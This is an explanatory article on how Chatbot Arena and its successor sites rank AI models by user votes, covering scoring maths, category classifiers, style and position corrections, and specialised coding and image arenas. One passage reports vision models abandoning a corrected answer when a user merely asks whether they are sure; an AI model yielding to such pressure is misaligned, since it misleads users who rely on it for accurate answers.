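# Chatbot Arena's category leaderboards and specialized arenas

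## How chat votes are sorted into category leaderboards

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks AI language models by its users' preferences. LMSYS, a university research group, opened it in the spring of 2023. It was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena. The first ranking, in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), covered nine models and about 4,700 votes. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) counted 9.24 million votes on 427 models in its text ranking alone.

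Each vote comes from a battle, in which two models answer a user's prompt side by side. The user can keep chatting until one model looks better and then vote for it, or choose "tie" or "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only after the vote. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, chose this format because people in a large crowd don't share a grading scale but can all pick the better of two answers. They also found that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of expert raters.

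The overall ranking combines votes on all kinds of prompts, from greetings to calculus problems. Someone who wants help with Python or with writing letters in French may be better served by a model ranked tenth overall. Arena therefore also publishes category leaderboards, which rank the same models on one kind of prompt at a time.

### From votes to scores

Plain win rates would mislead, because a model that mostly meets weak opponents wins more often. Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model instead. It gives every language model m a strength ξ(m) and makes the chance of a win depend only on the difference between two strengths:

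P(m beats m′) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ(m′) − ξ(m)))

The fitting procedure looks for the strengths under which the recorded votes are most probable. Arena then puts them on a scale borrowed from chess, where R is a model's Arena score:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A))/400))

If A leads by 100 points, the exponent is −0.25. Since 10^−0.25 is about 0.56, and 1/1.56 is 0.64, A should win about 64% of the battles that produce a winner. A 10-point lead lowers that to about 51%, so models separated by small gaps at the top of these lists are almost evenly matched.

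Arena removes some votes before this calculation. Li, Chiang and Dunlap (2024) describe the first deduplication in *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena*. Because new users often typed prompts like "hello", Arena capped the roughly 1,000 most common prompts at 25 occurrences each, which removed 8.6% of the votes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records a stronger version from July 2025 that removes around 10%, along with a filter for conversations in which the user tries to identify the model (under 4%). Since September 2025, Arena has also discarded votes from people whose voting pattern looks arbitrary.

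Each remaining battle counts for less if its pairing occurs often, so that a new or retired model with few battles still gets fair representation. This weighting widens the margin of error and produces more ties. Arena released the ranking code as an open-source package, Arena-Rank, in December 2025.

For each category leaderboard, Arena takes only the battles with that category's label and fits the models' strengths again. The rankings therefore depend on how battles are labeled.

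### How a battle gets its labels

Arena's *Definitions, Methods, and Insights*, an October 2024 post, sets out the sorting rules. The shares below come from LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers votes from April to July 2025. They add up to well over 100% because one battle can have several labels.

| Category | What puts a battle in it | Share, mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard prompts | A language model finds at least six of seven criteria in the prompt | 37.3% |
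| Coding | Code blocks, names of programming languages, keywords, commands | 25.8% |
| Instruction following | A language model applies a checklist | 21.0% |
| Multi-turn | The conversation has more than one turn | 17.8% |
| Long query | The prompt exceeds 500 tokens (word fragments) | 13.5% |
| Creative writing | A language model applies a checklist | 11.7% |
| Math | A language model applies a checklist | 6.9% |

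Languages have their own leaderboards too. A program called Polyglot detects the language of each prompt. Slightly more than half of the mid-2025 votes were on English prompts, and the rest were on prompts in over a hundred other languages.

Turn and token counts are clear-cut. The coding category is less so, because the 2024 rule checked for code blocks in the models' responses as well as in the prompt. Suppose a user asks how to rename a thousand photos. The battle can count as coding if one model replies with a short script, but it may not if both models explain which menus to click. The category therefore depended partly on how the models answered, and a model that often answers in code would have more of its battles counted as coding. It is unclear how much this affected the scores.

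On 16 October 2025 Arena tightened its rule for the coding category to exclude prompts that only resembled code, such as text with markdown formatting marks. It applied the change to old votes as well, which made the category smaller. Arena (2026) counted 1.15 million votes in the category in May 2026.

For hard prompts no keyword will do. Li and colleagues had Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, check more than a million prompts against seven criteria:

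- asks for a specific output
- covers a specific domain of knowledge
- has several levels of reasoning, components or variables
- calls for problem-solving
- calls for creativity
- requires technical accuracy
- relates to a real-world application

A prompt earns one point for each criterion it meets and counts as hard at six points. In May 2024, about 20% of the prompts were hard. "What is cake" scores one point, while a request for a homemade hydroponic solution for lettuce, with the precise amount of each nutrient, scores six. The language model only sorts the prompts, and users' votes still decide the ranking.

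The threshold favors technical prompts because a prompt can miss only one criterion. A request for a very difficult poem will usually fail, since it requires neither technical accuracy nor much domain knowledge. Still, the sorting separated models that had looked alike. Llama 3 8B was roughly level with an early version of GPT-4 on English prompts overall but well below it on the hard ones.

### Label Bench and its errors

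Arena builds its checklist classifiers with a four-step procedure called Label Bench. First, the team writes an instruction from the category's definition and tests it by hand. Next, it draws 2,000 to 5,000 battles at random and has one or more strong language models label them, with a manual check if needed. These labels serve as the ground truth. Then a smaller open model labels the same battles without writing out its reasoning, which saves time, and the team revises the setup until the two sets of labels match closely. Finally, the smaller model labels the entire collection, which held about 2 million prompts in October 2024.

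The checklist for the creative-writing category asks for originality, emotional or artistic expression, a personal perspective, or writing that goes beyond factual reporting. "Write a thank-you email" does not qualify, but a request for a humorously sarcastic one does. Arena compared Llama 3.1 70B's labels with those of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that, unlike Llama, was allowed to reason before answering. It reported an accuracy of 96.1%, a precision of 66.7% and a recall of 96.6%. This means that GPT-4o-mini agreed with two-thirds of the battles Llama labelled creative, and that Llama found nearly all the battles GPT-4o-mini considered creative.

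Those three percentages imply that about 76 of every 1,000 battles are truly creative. The classifier labels 109 battles creative, of which 73 belong in the category and 36 do not, and it misses 3. To derive these counts, let c be the number of truly creative battles per 1,000. The classifier finds 0.966c of them, and these make up 66.7% of the battles it labels creative, so it labels 1.448c in total. That gives 0.482c wrong labels and 0.034c misses. An accuracy of 96.1% means 39 errors per 1,000 battles, so 0.516c = 39 and c is about 76.

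One battle in three on the creative-writing leaderboard was therefore about something else. The high accuracy figure mostly reflects how easy it is to rule out prompts that are clearly not creative writing, such as a request for a spreadsheet formula. The misclassified battles pull each model's creative-writing score towards its score on other prompts. If two models are level on other prompts and one leads by 60 points on creative ones, the leaderboard would show a lead of roughly 40. Models far apart in score would keep their order, but models with similar scores can swap places. The effect may be smaller in practice, since the misclassified battles are probably borderline cases rather than random ones.

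By mid-2025 Arena had switched to another classifier, DeepSeek V3, and checked it against labels from four other language models, counting a label as true if at least two of them agreed. LMArena reported 87.6% precision and 85.6% recall for creative writing. Much of the gain over the earlier 66.7% seems to come from the new test, since the older Llama classifier scored 83.8% on it.

The new classifier found only 60% of the prompts that at least two of the four other models labeled hard, up from 49% for the old one. The change of classifier also makes it harder to infer what users want from changes in category size. Based on these error rates, the switch alone should enlarge the hard-prompt category by about a fifth, which would explain some of its growth from 20% of prompts in 2024 to 37% in 2025. The new classifier was much stricter about instruction following, and LMArena attributes most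 of that category's decline to the switch.

### How much the rankings differ

In 2024 Arena compared its leaderboards using Kendall's rank correlation, which measures how consistently two lists order each pair of models. A value of 1 means full agreement and −1 means a complete reversal. All the categories agreed fairly well. Coding, math and hard prompts were closer to one another than to creative writing, and instruction following was closest to the overall ranking. Some of this agreement arises because the same votes count in more than one category. For example, a difficult programming question counts in both coding and hard prompts. Among languages, the Latin-based ones agreed most, Chinese was closest to Japanese, and Korean matched the others less well.

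Individual models could still rank far from their overall position in some categories. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model trained to reason before answering, did much better on math and hard prompts but struggled with creative writing. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro did exceptionally well in creative writing but was weak in coding.

As hard prompts grew to about a third of the total, the category became less selective. On 5 November 2025 Arena added a narrower one, Arena Expert, which keeps only the 5.5% of prompts with the greatest reasoning depth and specificity. On the same day it introduced eight occupational leaderboards:

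- software and IT services
- writing, literature and language
- life, physical and social science
- entertainment, sports and media
- business, management and finance
- mathematics
- law and government
- medicine and healthcare

The fields vary considerably in size. Arena (2026) counted 3.09 million votes in November 2026 for software and IT, one of the largest fields. That was a third of all text votes.

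Some models with similar overall scores were far apart on expert prompts. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* (2025) compared scores as of 1 December 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1,460 overall and xAI's Grok 4.1 scored 1,465, so each should win about half of their decided battles. On expert prompts, Opus scored 1,545 and Grok 1,440, a gap that means Opus should win about 65% of decided battles. Models that reason at length before answering generally gained on expert prompts, though Opus 4.5 did better without that step. The "expert" label depends on the prompt, and a person who can write an expert question cannot always tell which of two expert answers is right.

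Differences of this kind persist among current models. These are three of the leading ones on 22 November 2026, with the creative-writing figures from Arena (2026):

| Model | Overall | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 1st, 1,527 points | 4th, 1,518 points |
| Muse Wonder (Meta) | 4th, 1,512 points | 12th, 1,488 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 8th, 1,502 points | 1st, 1,525 points |

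The ranks make the change look somewhat larger than it is. Claude Fable 5.2 wins 49% of decided battles against Muse Wonder overall and 55% in creative writing. In creative writing, it leads Gemini 4 Carbon by 7 points, which is equivalent to winning 51% of decided battles.

### Style control

Arena's 2024 list of categories also includes style control, which changes how a ranking is calculated rather than which battles it includes. It therefore works on the overall list and on any category.

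The motive was a suspicion that users reward long and nicely formatted answers. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four features to the Bradley-Terry model in August 2024: the difference between the two answers in length, and in the number of headers, bold passages and lists. With z for these differences and γ for their effects, the log-odds that A beats B become

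ξ(A) − ξ(B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

The length feature is the difference between the two answers' token counts divided by their sum. A 20-token gap gives 0.02 when the answers are 520 and 500 tokens long, but 0.33 when they are 40 and 20. If longer answers tend to win regardless of which model wrote them, the coefficient γ₁ accounts for that advantage, so the models' estimated strengths no longer include it.

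Length mattered far more than formatting. After controlling for style, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models at the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first.

The style correction can go too far because a regression on past votes cannot cleanly separate style from quality. For example, a worked explanation makes an answer to a reasoning problem both longer and better. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest randomized trials. The correction also depends on which features count as style. Chen, Chiang and colleagues later added emojis and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. In August 2025, Arena removed the correction from its search leaderboard because style had different effects there.

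### Battles inserted into ordinary chats

Arena also lets people chat with a single model of their choice. Since March 2026 it has turned 10% of these sessions into battles between two randomly drawn models, and since 12 May 2026 the votes from these battles have counted towards the leaderboards. This changes the mix of prompts, because the questions come mid-conversation and tend to be longer and harder, with more coding and more detailed instructions. Arena drops the battles that users skip, so every remaining battle has a winner.

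Arena found that users in these votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been talking to. It corrects for both biases as it does in style control, by adding terms to the Bradley-Terry model. One term captures the left-hand advantage in inserted battles and another captures the effect of a shared company, so the models' own scores are free of both biases, at least on average.

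A precursor of the second bias appeared in chats that continued after a vote. Since May 2025, users have been able to continue with two new models, which both receive the winning answer as context. About 30% of votes in the mid-2025 data came from these later rounds, and one session ran to 118 votes. LMArena noticed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better in later rounds while Google's Gemini models did worse, though their drop was smaller when the preceding answer came from another Gemini model. A multi-turn ranking therefore partly measures how well a model continues from another model's text.

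### Categories with few votes

Splitting the data into categories leaves some of them with few votes. Arena (2026) had 1.01 million votes for Russian in November 2026, but the French leaderboard of 21 December 2025, in LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025), had 52,096 votes for 178 models. A Baidu model ranked first with 1,503 points, plus or minus 47, based on 179 votes. Its possible rank ran from 1 to 38, so any of a few dozen models could have been the best for French.

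Small vote counts also bear on the main outside criticism of Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Arena let a few large companies test many unreleased versions and publish only the best result (Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4), and that it gave proprietary models more battles. Several of the researchers were at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. Arena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that any company may test several versions, and that picking the best adds only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, an advantage that disappears as new votes come in. In a category where a model has 179 votes, the effect of a lucky start will take much longer to disappear. Since September 2025, when Arena has tested a model anonymously before release, it has marked the model's score "preliminary" until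 enough new votes arrive.

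## Code completion and web apps in Copilot Arena, WebDev Arena and Code Arena

The coding category of the chat leaderboard ranks models by their answers in a chat window. Many programmers instead use AI in their code editor, where suggestions appear as they type. Other people ask for a whole web app and judge it by using it. Arena has collected votes on code suggestions and web apps in separate arenas.

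### Two suggestions in the editor

Copilot Arena is a free extension for Visual Studio Code, a code editor. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and UC Berkeley launched it in September 2024. When a programmer pauses for half a second, the extension sends the open file to two models and shows their suggestions one above the other. Pressing Tab inserts the top suggestion, and Shift+Tab the bottom one. The extension counts the insertion as a vote and then reveals the models' names.

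Copilot Arena has no button for a tie or "both are bad". A programmer who likes neither suggestion keeps typing without voting, so neither model's score drops when both produce useless code. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports 11,604 votes and more than 4.5 million suggestions, or about one vote per 390 suggestions.

The extension waits for both suggestions before showing either, so that the faster model gains no advantage. The slower model therefore sets the delay, and users accept fewer suggestions as the delay grows. When the extension picked all pairs equally often, the median delay was 1.61 seconds. The researchers replaced this with a weighted draw, in which the pair of models i and j comes up with probability

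P(i, j) = exp(θ(i, j)/τ) / Σ exp(θ(k, l)/τ)

The sum runs over all pairs. Using past response times, the researchers estimated how long the slower model in each pair usually takes, then chose the weights θ to shorten the expected delay. That goal alone would favor a few very fast pairs, but a larger constant τ counteracts this by bringing the probabilities closer together. With τ between 5 and 10, the median delay fell to 1.07 seconds and every model still received at least 2,000 votes.

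### Getting chat models to fill a gap

Programmers often work in the middle of a file, so a suggestion has to fit the code below the cursor as well as the code above it. Some coding models, such as DeepSeek Coder and Mistral's Codestral, were trained on this fill-in-the-middle task. Chat models were mostly trained to write from beginning to end, and they often got the formatting wrong or repeated existing code, even when they interpreted the problem correctly.

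Chi and colleagues worked around this by asking the model for more code than they needed. The model copies the last piece of code before the gap, writes the missing part, and then copies the first piece after the gap. The extension then deletes the copied code. For example, if the code above the gap ends with "total = 0" and the code below begins with "return total", the model returns both lines with a loop between them, and the extension keeps only the loop.

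They tested the method on 1,640 gaps in short programming problems, counting how often a model's first attempt passed the tests. The pass rate rose from 56.1% to 73.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 7.4% to 49.0% for Llama 3.1 70B. The method helped in 93% of the combinations of model and prompt template. Gemini 1.5 Pro was one exception, as its pass rate fell from 56.2% to 25.9% with one of the templates.

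Chat models might still have been at a disadvantage against models trained to fill gaps. To check, the researchers ran DeepSeek Coder with both its built-in method and the workaround. Its estimated strength was 0.07 with the built-in method and 0.06 with the workaround, on a leaderboard that ran from 0.07 down to −0.15. But DeepSeek retired the model before the workaround version had many votes, and that version's margin of error ran from −0.04 to 0.15. That range extends from fourth place to well above first, so the test could have missed a disadvantage of a few places.

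### Comparing ten models

Chi and colleagues published their results at ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference. The votes came from 1,642 users over three months. DeepSeek Coder and Claude 3.5 Sonnet led, with Codestral close behind. Five models of similar strength followed, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and GPT-4o-mini came last.

The researchers compared this order with other rankings using Spearman's rank correlation. The static benchmarks in the comparison use problems with automatic tests instead of votes.

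| Compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Arena's coding category | 0.62 |
| Arena's overall chat ranking | 0.48 |
| Three static benchmarks | 0.10, −0.10 and −0.15 |

Chi and colleagues conclude that human preferences probably capture something the benchmarks miss. But ten models are very few for comparing rankings. If two rankings of ten models are identical, moving one model from second place to ninth in one of them lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.66. By a standard approximation, the 95% range for a correlation of 0.62 is about 0 to 0.9, and for 0.10 it is about −0.6 to 0.7, so the difference between 0.62 and 0.48 means very little. Some of the disagreement must also come from the five middle models, whose order is partly chance.

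The evidence that the tasks themselves differ is better. Every Copilot Arena request included code, typically about 1,600 characters, and one in twenty included more than 18,000. Only 40% of the coding prompts in Arena's chats included any code, and only 2.6% were requests to fill a gap in code. Algorithm problems, which are common in coding benchmarks, made up 18% of Copilot Arena's tasks.

The researchers also split the votes in four ways and compared win rates for all 45 pairs of the ten models. They called a change in win rate substantial if it exceeded 16.6 percentage points.

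| Votes compared | Pairs with a substantial change |
|---|---|
| Website and server code against algorithm design | 14 (31.1%) |
| Longest fifth of the code contexts against the shortest fifth | 8 (17.8%) |
| Filling a gap against continuing from the end | 7 (15.6%) |
| Other programming languages against Python | 3 (6.7%) |

Llama 3.1 405B did substantially worse against four other models on website and server code than on algorithms. Gemini 1.5 Pro did better against three other models when the context was long. Qwen2.5-Coder, a fairly small model, did worse on long contexts and in languages other than Python. The researchers suspect that small models are trained on too many competition-style problems.

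Chance probably accounts for some of these changes. Each pair received about 258 votes on average, of which about 18%, or 46 votes, were on algorithm design. A win rate based on 46 votes has a margin of error of around 14 points, which is close to the threshold for a substantial change. The Python comparison probably had more votes on each side, so some of the difference between 31.1% and 6.7% may come from sample size. The type of task still seems likely to matter more than the language.

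### The advantage of the top suggestion

Users strongly favored the top suggestion. LMArena's *Copilot Arena* reports that it made up 82% of accepted completions in the first weeks, from 16 October to 11 November 2024. The later paper puts the figure at 86%. Tab, which accepts the top suggestion, is easier to press than Shift+Tab, which accepts the bottom one, but users weren't just pressing it by reflex. They took a median of 6 seconds to accept the top suggestion and 9 seconds to accept the bottom one.

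The extension places the two models in random order, so neither benefits from the top position more often than the other. The better model still leads on average, but by less. Suppose model A would win 62% of its votes against model B if position made no difference, giving it odds of 62 to 38, or 1.63. Suppose also that two equally good models would split the votes 82 to 18 in favor of the top one, so the top position multiplies a model's odds by 4.56.

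- With A on top, its odds are 1.63 × 4.56 = 7.43, and it wins 88% of the votes.
- With A at the bottom, its odds are 1.63 / 4.56 = 0.36, and it wins 26%.

Each order occurs half the time, so A wins about 57% overall. On Arena's scale, its lead drops from 85 points to about 51. If the top suggestion gets 86% of the votes, as in the paper, A wins 56% and leads by about 42 points. A's lead shrinks more if some users always take the top suggestion without comparing. If 64% of the votes were automatic and the rest unbiased, the top suggestion would again get 82% of the votes, but A would win only 54%.

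A smaller lead also takes more votes to distinguish from an even split, nearly three times as many for a 57% win rate as for a 62% win rate.

The paper's appendix reports the 86% figure but doesn't correct for it. Chi and colleagues fit the Bradley-Terry model without an intercept. An intercept would have measured the advantage of the top position here, so the published gaps between models are probably too small, although the order should be right apart from chance. When they added terms for response time and length, a few middle models swapped places, but the broad tiers stayed the same. Longer completions tended to win. Arena later included a position term of this kind in its correction for battles inserted into chats.

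### Code edits and the end of Copilot Arena

The extension also let programmers edit code by highlighting it, typing an instruction such as "fix the syntax please", and choosing between two proposed changes. The median instruction was only 34 characters long, so the models had to infer much of what the user wanted from the highlighted code.

LMArena's *Code Editing in Copilot Arena* ranked six models on about 3,000 votes. An October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet led with 1,058 points, ahead of GPT-4o with 1,024. GPT-4o-mini, which ranked last in code completion, came third with 1,011, but only 18 points separated third place from sixth, and the margins of error were about as large.

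By April 2025, Copilot Arena had more than 3,000 users in total and around 500 a day, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Copilot Arena Helps Rank Real World LLM Coding Abilities*. As of December 2026, it no longer appears in the menu of rankings on Arena's website. The researchers made the software open source but held back most of the code they had collected because it could contain private information. They published a small set of hand-checked examples and said they intended to release more over time. The examples show what people were working on, but outsiders can't use them to recalculate the ranking with a correction for position.

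### WebDev Arena: from a prompt to a running app

Copilot Arena dealt with a few lines of code at a time. In WebDev Arena, which opened in December 2024, two models each built a whole web app. Suppose a user typed "Build a simple chess game". Arena describes what happened next:

1. The site added fixed instructions to the prompt. They told each model to write a single file in TypeScript using React, a library for interactive pages, and to style it with a toolkit called Tailwind.
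2. Each model returned its answer in a structured format with separate fields for its plan, any extra software packages, the command to install them and the code. If a model couldn't produce this format itself, a small OpenAI model converted its answer.
3. The site ran each app in a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine that started in about 150 milliseconds.
4. The user played both games side by side and voted.

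The programmer Simon Willison, in *WebDev Arena*, pointed out that the arena specifically tested React, TypeScript and Tailwind. It could not measure whether a model was better with other web tools. Real projects also usually spread their code over many files.

Arena also ran the same models with and without the required format, and every model scored higher without it. One Gemini model gained 89 points, enough to win about five of every eight decided battles against its formatted version. Other models gained much less, so a ranking based on formatted responses partly measures how well each model handles the format.

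Arena also found that a large share of the votes came from the sample prompts on the start page. Deduplication cut the total by 40%, from 103,096 votes to 61,473, compared with roughly 10% in the chat data. The ranking hardly changed, apart from a few swaps involving models such as DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first in early 2025.

Ties made up 26% of the votes, against 35% in chat, and Arena takes this as a sign that web apps are easier to tell apart than chat answers. But 18% of all votes were "both bad", so only about 8% were for pairs of apps that users found equally good. Many apps failed because the model used a package that didn't exist or wrote code that wouldn't compile. When one app runs and the other shows an error, the choice is easy, but it is weak evidence of which model designs better apps.

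### Code Arena: building in several steps

Code Arena replaced WebDev Arena in November 2025. Models can now create, read and edit files over several steps while the user watches the app take shape, rather than having to deliver everything in one answer. Users still vote between two apps. LMArena's *The Next Stage of AI Coding Evaluation Is Here* says that the site records every action and that users should judge whether an app works, is easy to use and matches the request.

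LMArena restarted the ranking from zero because the old votes came from a different environment and scoring system. This was sensible because a model that struggled with the old format, or that is good at finding and fixing its own mistakes, could perform very differently under the new rules, and a combined score would not accurately measure performance under either system. By 16 December 2025, the new ranking had 66,698 votes on 31 models, according to LMArena's *WebDev Leaderboard* (2025). The old ranking stayed online separately for a while.

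Multi-step work also makes it harder to tell what is being ranked, because the result depends on the software that gives the model its tools. Since March 2026, Arena has listed some OpenAI models with the label "codex-harness", which means they run in the software of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Their scores reflect the combined performance of the model and that software.

Arena has since added several narrower rankings:

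| Ranking | Added | What the models build |
|---|---|---|
| HTML | 26 February 2026 | A web page in a single document |
| React | 26 February 2026 | An app with several files that have to work together |
| Image-to-WebDev | 15 April 2026 | A website or app based on an image |
| Fullstack | 28 July 2026 | A complete app, including the parts that run on a server |
| 3D | 24 November 2026 | Three-dimensional content |

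In May 2026 Arena also introduced seven categories for web development, based on more than 250,000 prompts. A prompt can belong to several. The largest category, with about 29% of prompts, covers requests modeled on a known product or website, such as a copy of the Windows 95 desktop. Simulations account for about 15%. At the time, Claude Opus 4.7 ranked high in all seven. GPT-5.5 did especially well in games and simulations, and Meta's Muse Spark did especially well in marketing sites and consumer apps. Games and simulations made up a shrinking share of prompts as people asked for more business websites and data tools.

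In the full-stack version, which goes furthest beyond the original single file, models can set up databases and user accounts, connect to outside services such as payment systems, run commands and search the web. Users have to make clear in the prompt that they want this kind of app (Arena, 2026). Voters who judge quickly also miss the most in these apps. Someone who tries two online shops for a few minutes will notice if the login fails, but probably not if one customer can read another's orders.

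### The latest standing

On 19 June 2026, the overall web development ranking was based on 391,241 votes on 90 models (Arena, 2026). Claude Fable 5 was first with 1,654 points. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had 1,593 points and cost less than a tenth as much. The 61-point gap means Fable 5 should win about 59% of their decided battles.

That order is out of date. In July, Arena recalculated Fable 5's score using only votes cast since July 1. By late October it had added many newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon.

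Code Arena's ranking uses different votes from the coding category of the chat leaderboard. In the coding category people judge chat answers, which may be an explanation, a command or a correction to a Python script, while in Code Arena they judge a working web app. The scores aren't on a common scale, so a model with 1,600 points in Code Arena isn't necessarily stronger than one with 1,500 in chat. The two rankings are easy to confuse. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)*, a page in the research group's benchmark tracker, describes WebDev Arena as "now a subset of" the text ranking.

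## Images as input and output in Vision Arena and Text-to-Image Arena

Arena ranks models on images in two main ways. In Vision Arena, people upload an image, ask about it and compare two written answers. In Text-to-Image Arena, they type a description and compare two images generated from it.

### Asking about an image

Vision Arena began in the same chat window as text battles. If a user attached an image to the first message of a battle, the site picked two vision models, which are language models that accept images as well as text. Otherwise it picked two ordinary language models. Chou, Dunlap and colleagues believe the shared window encouraged people who had come for text chat to try images too (*VisionArena*, 2024).

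The first ranking, in LMSYS's *The Multimodal Arena is Here!* (2024), used 17,429 votes from 10 to 25 June 2024. GPT-4o led with 1,226 points, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 1,209. Claude 3 Opus was well ahead of Gemini 1.5 Flash in text chat, but the two were about level on images.

In one early battle, a user uploaded a photo of a car's dashboard and asked how fast the engine was turning. Claude 3 Opus answered 1,650 to 1,700 revolutions per minute. GPT-4o answered 1,658, apparently taken from the clock, which read 16:58. The user pointed out that the needle was on 1,000, and both models agreed. When the user asked if they were sure, both changed their answers again. Anyone can catch mistakes like these by looking at the photo, but a wrong answer to a physics problem is harder to spot.

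Chou and colleagues released 230,000 conversations from February to September 2024, along with a small benchmark:

- VisionArena-Chat has 200,000 conversations with 45 models, from about 73,000 users in 138 languages.
- VisionArena-Battle has 30,000 battles with votes, covering 17 models, 14,031 users and 90 languages.
- VisionArena-Bench has 500 prompts for automatic testing.

About 15% of the conversations in the first part use a ready-made picture, which users could get by pressing a "random image" button. The researchers left these out of the battles. They also removed images with human faces to protect privacy, so the public data offers little evidence of how well models handle photos of people.

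To check users' votes, four PhD students judged a sample of 516 battles. The ranking based on their choices had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the users' ranking. On a subset of 100 battles, excluding ties, users agreed with the experts 72% of the time and the experts agreed with one another 77% of the time. With so few battles, the difference could be due to chance.

### Where longer answers won

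People asked the models to solve math problems, identify paintings and places, read tables, explain jokes and write stories. Most questions required reading text in the image. In direct chats, where users choose the model, they asked more about homework, diagrams and code, while battles contained more captions, humor and creative writing. The researchers suspect that people used the free direct chats for their daily work. The ranking counts only battles, so that work has less weight in it than in direct chats.

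This matters because style had the most influence on the lighter requests. The table shows the length coefficient in the style-control model and the share of "both bad" votes. A higher coefficient means that longer answers gained more.

| Kind of question | Effect of length | "Both bad" votes |
|---|---|---|
| Captioning | 0.46 | 11.3% |
| Creative writing | 0.36 | 14.2% |
| Humor | 0.30 | 18.5% |
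| Reading text | 0.25 | 20.6% |
| Coding | 0.20 | 29.4% |
| Homework | 0.19 | 31.1% |

Chou and colleagues suspect that most models describe images well enough for users to choose captions by style. The other rows fit this explanation, since length mattered less where both models failed more often. It mattered least, at 0.17, when users asked a model to identify something in the image. In that category, users favored answers that named more people, places and things, though these answers may also have been more accurate.

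InternVL2 was the highest-rated open model, ranking 9th overall and 7th for captions. Its answers were unusually long, and its rank fell in most categories when the researchers corrected for length and formatting.

### A benchmark and a training set from the same chats

Collecting enough votes for a new model takes days or weeks, so the researchers built VisionArena-Bench as a quick substitute. They grouped English single-turn prompts by topic and drew evenly from the groups. GPT-4o then compared each model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo on a five-point scale, judging every pair twice, once in each order.

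VisionArena-Bench's ranking of 16 models had a Spearman correlation of 0.97 and a Kendall correlation of 0.90 with the live ranking of 23 October 2024. The Kendall correlation means that the two rankings ordered about 6 of the 120 pairs of models differently. WildVision-Bench, an earlier benchmark built from another site's prompts, differed from the live ranking on about 18 pairs. VisionArena-Bench had some advantage in this comparison because it and the live ranking draw on the same site's users. The benchmark is now mostly of historical interest. Current models would probably beat GPT-4 Turbo on nearly every prompt, so it would do little to distinguish them.

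The researchers also trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on 100,000 conversations with the best models. For comparison, they trained the same model on 100,000 examples from LLaVA-Instruct, an older dataset. They tested both versions on MMMU, a set of exam questions with images, and on WildVision-Bench, which estimates human preference.

| Version of the model | MMMU | WildVision-Bench |
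|---|---|---|
| Trained on VisionArena | 43.0 | 56.9 |
| Trained on LLaVA-Instruct | 27.9 | 10.4 |
| Meta's own version | 50.7 | 47.2 |

The paper's abstract gives the MMMU gain over LLaVA-Instruct as 17 points, but the scores in the paper's table are 15 points apart. A judge model preferred the answers of the model trained on Arena chats to those of Meta's version, which used more than 3 million examples, but the Arena-trained model did worse on exam questions. The Arena-trained model learned from answers by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other strong models, so its gain over LLaVA-Instruct doesn't come only from the users' prompts.

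### When people asked vision models to draw

On 26 August 2025, Arena added Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, better known as nano-banana, to its image rankings. The model attracted many users, some of whom requested images in chats where the models could only reply with text. For example, a user might upload a selfie and ask to be shown on a beach. If one model apologizes and the other describes the beach, the user's vote doesn't measure how well either model understands images, but it would count as much as a vote on reading a chart.

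On 2 September Arena began using a language model to find these requests and remove them from the vision ranking. Six days later it added a similar filter to the text ranking. The changelog doesn't give the number of votes removed, but even a small share of misdirected requests could have mattered. By October 2025, nano-banana had 8.69 million votes for image editing, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview*. LMArena's *Vision Arena* (2025) had 532,681 votes on 6 October. If one in a hundred of those editing requests had gone to vision models by mistake, they would have equaled about a sixth of the Vision Arena total.

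On 13 March 2026, Arena (2026) counted 694,202 votes on 102 vision models. A Google model led with 1,288 points, plus or minus 8, and Google held four of the top five places. Anthropic's best model ranked 26th, but its newest models were missing from the ranking. Arena had added Claude Opus 4.6 to the text ranking on 6 February but didn't add it to the vision ranking until 31 March. By October it had also added Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and many others, so the March order is out of date.

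Some of the failures from 2024 may be out of date too. Chou and colleagues collected ten images that most or all of the models failed on, including a transit map where three leading models each named a different line connecting the same two stops. In June 2026, Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* reported that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 could consistently solve many image problems, though Google's Gemini models could not. That contrasts with Google's strong position in March, but the June tests covered newer models and checked for correct answers, while Arena's voters choose the answer they like better.

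### Choosing between two pictures

In Text-to-Image Arena, a user selects the image icon, types a description and votes on two anonymous pictures, as LMArena's *Learn how your votes power transparent AI progress* explains. Arena does not seem to have published a paper on this arena. The arena's exact launch date is unclear, but it existed by about April 2025, when LMArena (2025) listed text-to-image among the kinds of models it had evaluated. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a separate Text to Image Arena, where it supplies the prompts and members of the public judge the results, according to *Image Generators in the Arena*.

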